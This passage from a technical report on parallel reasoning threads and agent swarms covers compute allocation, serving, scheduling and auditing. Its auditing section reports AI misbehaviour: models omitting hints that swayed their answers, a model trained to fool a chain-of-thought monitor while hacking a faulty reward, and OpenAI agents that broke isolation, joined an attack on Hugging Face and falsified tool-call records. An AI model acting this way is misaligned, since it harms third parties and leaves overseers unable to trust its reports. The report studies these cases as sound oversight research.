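Google gave that description of Deep Think when it released the mode in its Gemini app in August 2025. The description fits several designs, including a model that opens threads as it goes and a fixed number of threads with a trained merging step. The parallel agents in GPT-6 Pro and the agent teams that Google previewed in November are also product features, and their existence isn't evidence that reinforcement learning shaped how they divide compute.

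Zhang makes the same distinction for coding products. Anthropic's engineering account of sixteen parallel copies of Claude that built a C compiler together describes how the agents worked, but not whether Anthropic trained Claude to coordinate them. To find out how a product allocates compute, a buyer would have to ask the developer or measure it.

### The Navier–Stokes run as a case of allocation

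The largest publicly described run took place in September 2026. OpenAI's agents worked on one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which asks whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion always stay smooth in three dimensions. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents proved they don't. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, but mathematicians outside the company had not yet reviewed it when TechSpot reported on it that month.

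The run went through several rounds of allocation:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers started agents on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. They had heard rumors that two of the problems had been solved, and they had a new internal model.
2. They divided the agents into groups, and agents could send messages only within their group. Some groups received the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that call for a proof of smoothness, and others the versions that call for a disproof.
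3. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours. It concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.
4. The researchers judged that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available.
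5. They encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts.
6. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received such prompts found the proof, about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

People therefore made the largest allocation decisions, choosing which problems to attempt, which version each group received, and when to move agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes the agents as directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The system worked out the mathematics and coordinated within each group. OpenAI doesn't describe how agents in a group divided the work, whether one of them acted as orchestrator, or what made an agent abandon an approach. The run is good evidence of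 what a large group of agents can produce under human direction, but it provides almost no evidence of how well a model allocates compute on its own.

The move to Navier–Stokes is consistent with the gain formula. The Euler result raised the estimated chance that further agents would succeed on Navier–Stokes, a closely related problem, so the expected gain from each agent was higher there than on the other problems.

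OpenAI counted about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages for Navier–Stokes, the problem that gave the main result, and 300 billion tokens and 4.9 million messages for all problems together. Navier–Stokes therefore took about 43% of the tokens. Averaged over 10,000 agents, that problem used 13 million tokens per agent, with about one message for every 48,000 tokens. These averages are rough because several groups worked on the problem and agents joined during the run.

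The software developer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The internal model's actual cost per token isn't public.

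### Do more agents solve harder problems?

The author Ramez Naam argues that adding agents speeds up work more than it helps solve harder problems. Moonshot's results fit that view. On WideSearch the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast, while on BrowseComp it was only 3.5 points more accurate than one agent that managed its context.

If each independent attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, then 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If a harder problem lowers the chance per attempt to 1 in 10,000, reaching 63% takes 10,000 attempts, and so ten times the compute. A single agent that started afresh each time would have the same chance of success after the same number of attempts, so running them in parallel only produces the result sooner.

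At a large enough scale, though, the difference between speed and capability matters much less in practice. If 10,000 agents worked for all 88 hours, they did 880,000 agent-hours of work, which would take one agent about 100 years. Nobody would wait that long, so the problem would stay unsolved. Any work the agents duplicated would make their real advantage smaller than this comparison suggests.

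Those who expect larger returns have to assume that agents can build on each other's partial results. Suppose a proof needs three steps in order, and an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding each one. An agent working alone finds all three with probability 1 in a billion, so the chance that any of 10,000 isolated agents succeeds is about 1 in 100,000. If the agents instead share each step as soon as one of them finds it, at least one of the 10,000 almost certainly finds each step, and the group succeeds more than 99.9% of the time with no more attempts per agent.

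That result depends on conditions that many tasks don't meet:

- The problem has intermediate results that are useful on their own. A proof has lemmas, but a single difficult judgement may have nothing comparable.
- The system can tell a correct intermediate result from a wrong one. If it accepts a false lemma, sharing spreads the mistake to every agent.
- The agents keep trying different things. Shared results can also lead them all to the same approach, as Virk and colleagues observed with shared memory.
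- Each step is within reach of some agent. If the chance of finding a step is zero, sharing doesn't help.

Mathematics meets the first two conditions unusually well. In the Navier–Stokes run, the researchers kept the groups apart at first and pooled their insights later. This preserves variety early on and still lets agents build on each other's findings.

It is unclear how much the number of agents contributed, because OpenAI changed the model partway through the run, supplied the Euler solution, and reports no comparison with a smaller group. About 100 agents solved the Euler problem, so the strength of the model may matter more than the size of the group.

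The test by Virk and colleagues suggests that orchestration brings more than speed. With the same number of attempts in every arrangement, the orchestrator found better solutions on four of five tasks. Its advantage came from choosing which earlier work to build on. A laboratory could run the same test on large groups by comparing 100 agents with 10,000, with and without shared results, on problems that a program can check. Both groups would use the same model and the same total number of tokens. If the larger group solved problems that the smaller one never solved, the gain would be more than speed.

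## Running the threads on shared hardware

Threads usually run on hardware that many users share, so the time a fork saves depends on the serving software as well as the controller.

### One fork and join, step by step

Take the earlier example of a 2,000-token opening, threads of 3,000, 5,000 and 4,000 tokens, and an ending.

1. The server decodes the opening and keeps the results for its 2,000 tokens in the KV cache. The opening finishes with a list of subtasks and a marker that requests the fork.
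2. Software turns each subtask into a separate sequence. In *ThreadWeaver*, a program outside the serving engine sends one request per subtask. The modified engine that Yang, An and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multiverse* counts the subtasks and creates the sequences itself.
3. The three sequences share their prefix. SGLang, an open serving engine, arranges cached text as a tree that branches wherever two requests diverge, so it stores the opening once. By the end, the threads and their opening fill 14,000 tokens of cache instead of 18,000.
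4. The engine decodes in batches. Each decode step adds one token to every active sequence, including those of other users.
5. The threads finish at different times. The shortest leaves the batch after 3,000 tokens, but the join has to wait for the 5,000-token thread. A thread that never generates its end marker stops at its maximum length.
6. The engine or the outside program joins the results, and the model writes the ending.

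When hardware is nearly idle, batching lets it run extra threads with little added time. Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues explain in *Group Think* (2025) that a device serving a single request uses only a small part of its processor, because it spends most of each step moving the model's weights out of memory. Several threads can share that transfer. In Yang and colleagues' tests with a 32-billion-parameter model and outputs of 4,000 tokens, memory remained the bottleneck from 1 to 128 sequences, so extra threads hardly slowed each step.

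### Two ways to join

The quickest way to join the three threads would be to attach their caches to the opening's cache and continue from there. The combined cache would differ from an ordinary one in its token positions and in which other tokens each token drew on through attention.

Each cache entry includes a key, which the model compares with later tokens, and the key encodes the entry's position. Many models encode the position with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the key by an angle that grows with the position. All three threads start directly after the opening, so the joined cache has three tokens at position 2,001, three at 2,002 and so on.

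In ordinary text, a token's cached entries depend on everything before it. The model computed the second thread's entries without access to the first thread, so they contain nothing from it. A model trained only on ordinary text has never used such a cache.

The positions of cached tokens are easy to correct. *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (2025) moves a cached token from position j to position j′ by rotating its key through an angle proportional to j′ − j. But rotation can't add information that a thread never had. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) corrects the positions in its agents' caches and still needs two trained parts, one to adjust the caches and one to adapt the model that reads them.

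Multiverse instead trains the model on the unusual pattern, in which all threads start at the same position, none attends to another, and the text after the join continues from the furthest position any thread reached. In the example, the threads end at positions 5,000, 7,000 and 6,000, so the text after the join starts at 7,001. The engine joins the threads' caches without copying them, by listing their memory locations in order.

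ThreadWeaver joins the threads as text. Its outside program puts the opening and then all three threads into one new request, and a standard engine prefills whatever it has not already cached. The cache already holds the opening followed by the first thread, so the engine processes only the other two threads. Prefilling those 9,000 tokens takes much less time than decoding them did. The new cache entries for each of these two threads also reflect the threads before it, as in ordinary text.

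| | Linked caches (Multiverse) | Joined text (ThreadWeaver) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | Modified SGLang | Standard engine, such as SGLang or vLLM |
| Text to process at the join | A marker | 9,000 tokens and a marker |
| Position where the ending starts | 7,001 | 14,001 |
| Special attention pattern in use | Yes | No |
| Main risk | The engine may lose a cache before the join | Later threads may be long, and each request may have to queue |

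Xie and Lian warn that another request can push a thread's cache out of memory before Multiverse's join has used it, which forces the engine to process that thread again. They say this problem led the Multiverse team to limit its batch size. In the main text of the Multiverse paper, Yang and colleagues mention no such limit and report a stable speed-up up to a batch size of 128. Lian co-led ThreadWeaver, a competing design, which is a reason for builders to test Xie and Lian's claim on their own hardware.

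Joining the text is easier for most builders because it works with engines they already run. *ThreadWeaver* reports that neither the second prefill nor the extra requests became a bottleneck in its tests. Linked caches are more attractive when threads are very long and a team can maintain its own engine.

### Threads that read each other's tokens

Some systems let threads use each other's partial output before their results are combined. In Group Think, one model runs several threads, and each new token can draw on everything the threads have written so far. A thread can change course mid-sentence if another is already doing the same work.

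Hsu and colleagues describe two ways to run the threads. On a personal device, the threads form a small batch and use capacity that a single request would leave idle. In a data centre, each thread gets its own range of positions, for example 110 to 169 for one and 170 to 219 for another, and each step writes one token per thread into a common cache. A new token can attend to everything already in that cache, so each thread can use the others' tokens without any change to the attention mechanism. The server can also batch the threads with ordinary requests.

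The tests used existing models, without special training, on listing items, problems that divide into parts, and programming. With N threads, the model progressed about N times as fast as a single chain until the task was nearly complete. In programming, the single chain stayed far from a full solution, while runs with more than four threads often reached one. These speed-ups are measured in tokens per thread, not seconds, and listing items is close to an ideal case because threads can divide a list almost completely.

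*Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues, 2025) also gives threads a shared cache, but each thread can arrange the cached blocks in a different order. With RoPE, position affects attention only through the distance between two tokens, so the engine can rotate the new token's query, which it compares with the cached keys, and leave the keys unchanged. All threads can then use one copy of the cache, and the engine avoids the work of moving every block separately for each thread.

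Rodionov and colleagues gave the threads no planned subtasks and no training. They report that reasoning models such as QwQ-32B could already divide work and check one another's results. They evaluated the method on 512 problems from the LIMO mathematics dataset, where a single thread with 16,384 tokens scores 89.65%. Parallel threads can raise that score by at most about 10 points, so the method's main possible benefit on such problems is speed.

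Yang and colleagues argue that methods of this kind work only on short texts with simple forks, because the model runs in a way it was not trained for. The rotation method also assumes full attention with RoPE. Many recent open models mix full-attention layers with linear-attention layers, which compress earlier text into a running state. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) keeps the Hogwild! method for full-attention layers and adds a way to combine the states of linear-attention layers.

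### The scheduler as a second allocator

The scheduler is the part of the serving software that selects which sequences take part in each decode step. It can change the effect of a controller's decision in several ways:

- A batch limit caps the number of sequences that run together. If a controller opens 64 threads and the server has room for 20, the other 44 wait.
- Cache eviction removes stored results to free memory. The engine has to process that text again before the thread can continue.
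- Preemption pauses a running request. The server then either keeps its cache, which takes up memory, or evicts it and pays for the reprocessing later.
- Priority rules can favor certain customers or requests that are close to a deadline.

If an outside program sends each thread as a separate request, the scheduler may have no information that the threads belong together. Delaying one thread then delays the whole join. A time limit can also end a delayed thread before it produces an answer, even though the controller did not prune it.

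Delays also affect the stopping rules. Parallel-Probe compares threads at equal lengths, so one slow thread holds up each comparison. A program that applies Adaptive-Consistency to parallel threads as they finish will stop if the first four answers agree but continue if they split 3–1. If a delay makes a dissenting thread finish fifth instead of fourth, the program may stop before counting its answer.

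### PACE: a scheduler for forked requests

Forking a request also slows other users' requests, because the extra threads add time to the decode step they all share. *Pacing Branch Parallelism in LLM Serving* (Gandhi, Hari and colleagues, 2026) calls this added time the branch externality. The longer step produces several tokens for the forked request but only one for a request running a single chain.

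Their scheduler, PACE, first reserves one token per step for every active request. It then adds further threads only if the step will still finish in time for the request with the earliest deadline. If T₀ is the predicted time for the basic step and D is the time left until that deadline, PACE allows a step of up to

T₀ + ρ × max(0, D − T₀)

where ρ is the share of the spare time that it may use, normally 0.8. Suppose the basic step takes 18 milliseconds and the most urgent request needs its next token within 50. PACE can then lengthen the step to 18 + 0.8 × 32 = 43.6 milliseconds. If heavier load raises the basic step to 45 milliseconds, the limit is 49, which leaves room for very few extra threads.

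PACE recalculates this at every step with little overhead, because holding back a thread requires no eviction. The shared prefix stays in memory for the request's other threads, and the waiting thread's own cache is usually small. If memory does run out, the engine preempts the whole request. When there isn't room for every thread, the operator's settings determine which requests go first.

Gandhi and colleagues tested PACE with Qwen3-32B on eight A100 GPUs, using a ten-hour request pattern based on Microsoft Azure traffic. Half the requests could fork, into an average of about four threads, and the target was 50 milliseconds per token. The table compares PACE with a server that runs all available threads at once.

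| Load | Average step, all at once | Target met, all at once | Average step, PACE | Extra threads PACE admits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 ms | 89% | 36 ms | Nearly all |
| Moderate | 85 ms | 45% | 42 ms | About 47% |
| High | 148 ms | 41% | 48 ms | About 35% |

Over the whole test, PACE met the target 99% of the time, and running all threads at once met it less than half the time. A limit that adjusted itself after missed targets met it only 79% of the time, because it reacted too late and applied the same width to every request. PACE's goodput, the output delivered within the target, was 1.77 times that of a server without forking and 1.48 times that of running all threads at once. On five other models, it was 1.72 to 2.15 times that of a server without forking.

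The claim that extra threads hardly slow a step also needs qualifying, because in these results running all threads at once raised the average step time from 18 to 38 milliseconds, even at low load.

The target covers the time per token, so a system can meet it and still deliver a complete answer late. If three threads of 1,000 tokens advance together at 48 milliseconds per step, they finish in 48 seconds. If the scheduler advances only one of them per step, they take 144 seconds. The critical path is 1,000 tokens in both cases, so a builder also needs to know the load to predict the wait.

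### Token savings and clock time

*ThreadWeaver* measured clock time on 50 problems from MATH-500, with eight runs per problem and no other requests on the hardware. Ordinary decoding on one GPU took an average of 162.34 seconds. With threads spread across four GPUs, the average was 142.21 seconds, a 1.14x speed-up. On the full benchmark, the speed-up measured in tokens was 1.23x. *ThreadWeaver* attributes the smaller speed-up in clock time to system overhead.

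If a team has to reserve all four GPUs for the parallel run, the run uses 569 GPU-seconds, compared with 162 for the single chain. It finishes 12% sooner but uses 3.5 times as much GPU time. Much of that time is probably idle, since ThreadWeaver's self-training examples had about 2.5 threads per fork and only one thread runs between forks. The test did not include batching the threads on a single GPU, which might have given most of the speed-up without the extra hardware.

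Pan and colleagues measured a larger benefit on Countdown. At about 5 seconds per puzzle, their forking model solved 75.2% of the puzzles, compared with 57.3% for the single chain. They used a server with eight GPUs, one for the parent thread and seven for the child threads, so the forking model had far more compute available.

A majority vote would be a fairer baseline, because it can also use several GPUs. In the comparison at 20,000 total tokens, a vote over seven single chains solved 66.6% of the puzzles. Seven GPUs could run those chains in parallel in little more time than one chain takes. By that estimate, forking adds about 9 percentage points at equal waiting time, and the rest of the 18-point gap comes from more hardware.

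Yang and colleagues report that most of Multiverse's answers ran 18.5% faster on average with one request at a time, and that the fastest ran 2.1 times as fast. Those figures measure time per generated token, so they overstate the time saved if forking makes an answer longer.

A builder should therefore measure how long complete answers take under the load the product will face, and count the GPUs each method uses. A fork can save time with little effect on other users when the server has spare capacity, but on a busy server it may only take processor time from them or wait in a queue. An operator using ThreadWeaver's model can turn forking off during busy hours.

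### Why a repeated run can give a different answer

At temperature zero, a model always chooses its most likely next token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time. On a shared server it often doesn't, because other users' requests can change how the processor does its arithmetic.

Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. When rounding to three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A model with billions of parameters adds up billions of products for each token. Serving software often changes how it divides these sums among the processor's cores as the batch grows or shrinks, which changes the order of addition.

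The differences are tiny and usually have no effect, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally likely. All later text depends on that token, so the two runs can then diverge completely. Eviction can have the same effect, since the engine recomputes through prefill what it first computed by decoding.

Systems with many threads have many more chances to diverge. If such a change happens once in 100,000 tokens on average, a run of 15,000 tokens has a 14% chance of at least one, and a vote over 64 threads totaling 1.1 million tokens is almost certain to have one. A single change may not affect the vote, but it may alter the parent's list of subtasks and therefore every thread that follows.

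Batch-invariant computation prevents this by adding numbers in the same order at every batch size, but it is slower. The fastest method is often to split one long sum among many cores when the batch is small and to give each core whole sums when it is large, and a batch-invariant method can't switch between the two. The slowdown depends on the model, the hardware and the load, so a team has to time its own workload with and without batch invariance. The original run must also use batch-invariant computation, because switching it on later can't reproduce an earlier batch.

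When threads choose tokens at random, reproducing their output requires controlling the random numbers as well as keeping the arithmetic identical. Gandhi and colleagues prove that if each isolated thread has its own fixed random seed, the order in which a scheduler runs the threads does not affect their output, apart from numerical differences. If threads share one random number generator, a delay can change which thread receives which number.

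The proof doesn't cover threads that read each other's tokens, as in Hogwild! Inference and Group Think. If the scheduler delays one of those threads, the others have less of its text to read and may generate different text. The proof also doesn't cover a controller that acts on whichever threads finish first. To repeat either kind of run, a team has to reproduce the timing of the threads as well as their seeds.

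This matters for debugging and for audits that replay runs. If a team removes one thread and the answer changes, the cause may be the missing thread or the changed batch. Without batch-invariant computation, the team should first repeat the unchanged run several times to see how often its answer changes. It should also store every thread's tokens, the seeds, the order in which threads finished, and any preemptions or evictions, because it may not be able to reproduce the run.

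## Why the allocation decisions are hard to audit

An auditor checks whether a controller shares out compute as the developer claims, and whether its choices help. For a single decision, such as opening a fourth thread or ending the second, there are four things to find out:

1. What did the controller decide?
2. What information did it have?
3. Why did it choose that option?
4. What would have happened otherwise?

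Some controllers make this easier than others, even when the operator keeps complete logs.

| Controller | Decision | Information | Reason | Alternative outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | In the log | Vote counts or confidence scores | The rule itself | Unknown |
| Small trained network | In the log | A few numbers | None stated | Unknown |
| Model that forks its own reasoning | The fork instruction | Everything in its context | The text before the fork, if that was the cause | Unknown |
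| Orchestrator | Calls that create agents and give them tasks | Its context, including the agents' messages | Its written reasoning, if that was the cause | Unknown |

When a controller follows a fixed rule, an auditor can work out the reason for every decision by hand, but this isn't always possible with other controllers. In addition, no log records what would have happened if the controller had chosen differently.

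### Decisions with no stated reason

A log can record that Dai and colleagues' controller requested two more samples when the vote stood at 5–3, but an auditor can't read the reason from the network's parameters. The training labels may not explain the decision either, since some of CoRefine's labels were calculated with a formula from the network's own input.

A model that forks its reasoning starts the fork by generating a single marker token. It may write out its reasons for forking first, but the format does not require this.

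Researchers have looked more closely at a similar choice, whether to call a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reduces this choice to whether the marker that opens a tool call is the most likely first token of the reply. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations, shared across prompts, that induced tool calls when added and suppressed them when subtracted, in tasks such as web retrieval, database queries and email. Orchestrators create agents through tool calls, so delegation may work similarly, although dividing a problem among agents is a more complex choice than sending an email.

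An auditor who finds relevant information inside a model can't assume it drove the decision. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a simple classifier could predict from the model's hidden states whether a request needed a tool, even when the model then failed to act accordingly.

The last paragraph before a fork can also mislead an auditor, because the model may have made its decision before writing it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) followed agents in a small grid world and found that their preference for an action settled well before the written reasoning ended. Editing the reasoning still strongly changed which action the agent preferred, much more than editing a hidden representation that predicted how decisive the agent was.

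### Stated reasons that are not the cause

A stated reason is faithful if it describes what produced the decision. Researchers can rarely check this directly, because the true cause is usually unknown. Instead, they often introduce a known cause by adding a hint to a question. They then check whether the answer changes and whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints included an opinion from the user, a visual pattern, metadata and a way to exploit the grader. They changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint.

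| Group | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest-scoring model | 89.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest-scoring model | 39.7% |
| Hints based on the user's opinion, all models | 53.9% |
| Consistency hints, all models | 35.5% |

Even the best model failed to mention the hint in one out of ten answers that the hint influenced. Model family and training method predicted this omission rate better than model size did, so an auditor can't assume that a larger model's explanations are more faithful.

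The exact rates depend on how the researcher counts an acknowledgment. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to be explained by the classification method.

These questions did not involve threads, but an orchestrator could give a false reason in the same way. If its prompt contains an example with eight agents, it might create eight agents and write that the task has eight natural parts. That explanation sounds plausible, but the real cause may be the example.

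A keyword search in Young's study found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment when they answer. But answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning and have less room to mention a hint, which may be a simpler explanation. Either way, an auditor who sees only the answers misses most of the evidence.

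Training for shorter reasoning can make this worse, which matters to builders who penalise a long critical path. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested whether a model's reasoning predicts its answers to related questions, as faithful reasoning should. Training for brevity mostly made the reasoning less predictive, but some methods shortened it by 40% to 65% without this effect. The models also acknowledged biasing factors about as often as before.

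In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a model's internal activations could get around unreliable explanations, using behavior that arose naturally. In one case, the parameter names "max" and "min" led a model to describe a function called randomNum incorrectly in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

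The researchers then gave a second model the transcript and a proposed edit and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behavior. Three tools that translate internal activations into readable descriptions did not improve its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior, but one tool's output explicitly linked them as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had an effect. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide a particular behavior, so success in such tests is weak evidence that a tool can explain ordinary decisions.

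### Detecting a behavior without knowing its cause

An auditor may only need to detect unwanted behavior by a controller, such as opening threads that repeat one another, without knowing the true reason for every decision. The ability to do this is called monitorability, and it doesn't always coincide with faithfulness.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed the difference between faithfulness and monitorability in three open-weight reasoning models. In a task about security vulnerabilities, they found evidence that an internal representation influenced the model's output, but a monitor that also had the reference answer did no better than one that always guessed the most common category. In a task where the prompt cited an authority, a monitor correctly separated changed answers from unchanged ones,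 but seven analyses failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculate how much a monitor can gain from reading the reasoning. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether a fork contains two threads with the same task. The uplift, δ, is the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. It obeys

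0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the property once the prompt is known.

For example, suppose half of a model's forks are redundant and the prompt doesn't indicate which ones. Reading the reasoning raises the estimated chance of redundancy to 60% for half the forks and lowers it to 40% for the rest. The mutual information is then 0.020 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), so the uplift can be at most 20 percentage points. The actual uplift is 10 points, from 50% accuracy to 60%.

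A model's reasoning helps a monitor only if it carries information about the specific property of the output that the monitor checks. For example, if the reasoning determines the topic of each thread but not how many threads the model will open, it doesn't help a monitor that checks the number of threads.

A real monitor does worse than the ideal one for two reasons, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap and elicitation error. The information gap is the monitor's failure to work out from the reasoning what the model will do. It could arise if a model gives its threads instructions in abbreviations that the monitor can't interpret. Elicitation error is misjudging the output despite knowing what it will be. For example, a monitor might read two task descriptions without realising that they lead to the same calculation. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger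 problem with current models, which have little ability to hide information in their reasoning.

Training can also teach a model to mislead its monitor. In one experiment, a model trained on mathematics problems with a faulty reward that accepted any negative number as correct. It also earned a reward when a monitor found no sign of cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give a negative answer. A team that rewards a controller for giving acceptable reasons runs the same risk.

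The theory assumes that the property depends only on the prompt and the output. It therefore applies to a controller's decision, but not to the reason for that decision or to what a pruned thread would have produced.

### Outcomes that never occurred

A thread that the controller ends early never produces the answer that would show whether ending it was a good decision. Suppose a controller starts 100 threads and ends 30 of them early, and 42 of the 70 that finish are correct. If all 100 had finished, anywhere from 42 to 72 could have been correct, depending on how many of the 30 ended threads would have reached the right answer.

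More logs of the same kind don't narrow this range, because the same share of outcomes is missing from each. Parallel-Probe collects provisional answers before it prunes a thread, and these give some evidence of the missing outcomes. But a thread that gave a wrong answer at its last probe might have corrected it later.

Logs contain even less information about threads that never started. If a system stops after four votes, its log doesn't show what the fifth would have been. A team that retrains the controller on these logs has the same gap in its training data, because the logs cover only the options the controller chose.

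An auditor can test an allocation decision by rerunning the problem with the decision reversed. This requires comparing many runs of each version, because the answer can change from one run to the next even when nothing else does.

The number of runs needed to detect an effect depends on its size. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 responses per prompt and counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate of a behavior by at least 50 percentage points. Allocation decisions often change accuracy by only a few points. At a success rate of around 50%, it takes about 800 runs of each version for a 5-point difference to be twice its standard error. That many runs may be practical for short mathematics problems, but rarely for agents that work for hours.

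### What a join leaves out

A join can remove evidence even when every thread finishes. In the earlier example with three threads and 200-token summaries, the model generated 15,000 tokens, but the parent's context held only 3,600 at the end. An auditor who has only that context can read less than a quarter of the run.

The summaries show what information the parent had from its threads, because it received nothing else from them, but they are poor evidence of whether that information was sound. A thread that reports finding no solution may have checked every case or reached its length limit halfway through, and the parent may treat both reports the same way. To find out which happened, the auditor needs the thread's own text.

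### One result for many decisions

A run may contain dozens of decisions to fork, wait or stop, but it usually ends in a single score. A log of final scores doesn't distinguish good forks from bad ones, and neither do training methods that give every thread the same advantage.

Deleting threads one at a time can give the wrong answer about which of them mattered. Suppose threads A and B each find the correct result. Deleting either one makes no difference because the other still has the result, so both appear useless, even though deleting both would make the run fail. If the answer instead requires one result from A and another from B, deleting either makes the run fail, so each appears to deserve all the credit.

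Testing every combination of threads would make an audit conclusive, but the number of combinations doubles with each added thread. Ten threads have 1,024 combinations, so running each one 30 times would take 30,720 runs for a single problem.

Finding out why a team of agents failed is now its own research problem. *DCFA* (2026) proposes a method that searches for causal links in the record and checks them locally, drawing on studies in which language models simulate interventions from text. A simulated intervention uses much less compute than a rerun, but its prediction of what would have happened may be wrong.

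### No single record of the plan

In a single chain, the plan and each change to it appear in one text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that in a system of agents, the planning and discussion behind a decision are spread over many contexts and handoffs, so no single log contains all of it. One agent may propose a division of work, a second may revise it, and a third may assign the tasks without access to the original proposal.

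An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how much work it can take to put such a record together. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed these events. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided.

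The reconstruction involved several steps that a better log would have made unnecessary:

- The messages came as 1.2 million separate entries, most of them fragments of files, which the investigators had to sort and reassemble.
- The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run but not for individual actions. The investigators estimated those times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.
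- To establish who knew what, they traced messages back to the agents that had written and read them.
- To estimate how much was missing, they took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had produced each one.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later shared a broader set, and the investigators worked with about 1,300 in total. They substantially expanded and revised their report because of the additional data. They estimate that their final data covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The agents had falsified the records of tool calls in more than 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were small and easy to spot.

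Nobody could have read all the transcripts in the time available. Many ran to several million tokens. Even if they averaged one million, a person reading 400 tokens a minute would need about 54,000 hours, or 27 working years.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. One agent left out much of the data for a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, so their summaries could make its behavior look more innocent than it was. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. METR says that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but an investigation of this size would have been impossible in six days without AI.

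This case was unusually large, and the agents had not been set up to work as a team. An orchestrator with five agents leaves a record that one person can read in an afternoon or a week, depending on the length of the runs.

### What outsiders can see

An auditor outside the company often cannot see the raw reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written for the o3 and o4-mini models, explains that users see only a summary of it. The system also discards the reasoning after each turn of a conversation, so if a user later asks the model why it made a choice, the model has to reconstruct the reason from the remaining text.

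OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are an exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host these models can return the full reasoning, and notes that OpenAI's own hosted models don't offer this.

Users may not receive even a summary of the reasoning. In the OpenAI developer forum post *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, JD42 reported that one of the summary settings had stopped returning any text. A summary also loses information beyond what was lost when the threads were joined, and the user can't tell whether it omitted the sentence that explains a fork.

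*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what three leading developers publish about their models' reasoning. The table follows the paper, except for OpenAI's entry in the first row, which comes from METR's report.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for outside evaluators | Gave METR and Redwood raw reasoning for their investigation | Would generally seek to share architecture details that are highly relevant to risk | May give access to raw reasoning for a specific assurance purpose |
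| Readability of the reasoning | Reports evidence | Reports evidence | Reports a score on a fixed scale |
| Faithfulness | Reports some tests | Reports some tests | No systematic results in its safety reports |
| How well monitors detect harmful behavior | Reports results | Reports results | Reports results |
| Gain from reading the reasoning as well as the actions | Reports results since GPT-5.4 Thinking | Reports results on a sabotage test | Compares monitors that read actions, reasoning or both |

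The developers use different tests and measures, so a buyer can't rank them by these results. Most of the results come from the developers' private evaluations, which outsiders can't repeat without the raw reasoning. None of the categories covers how a system divides compute among threads.

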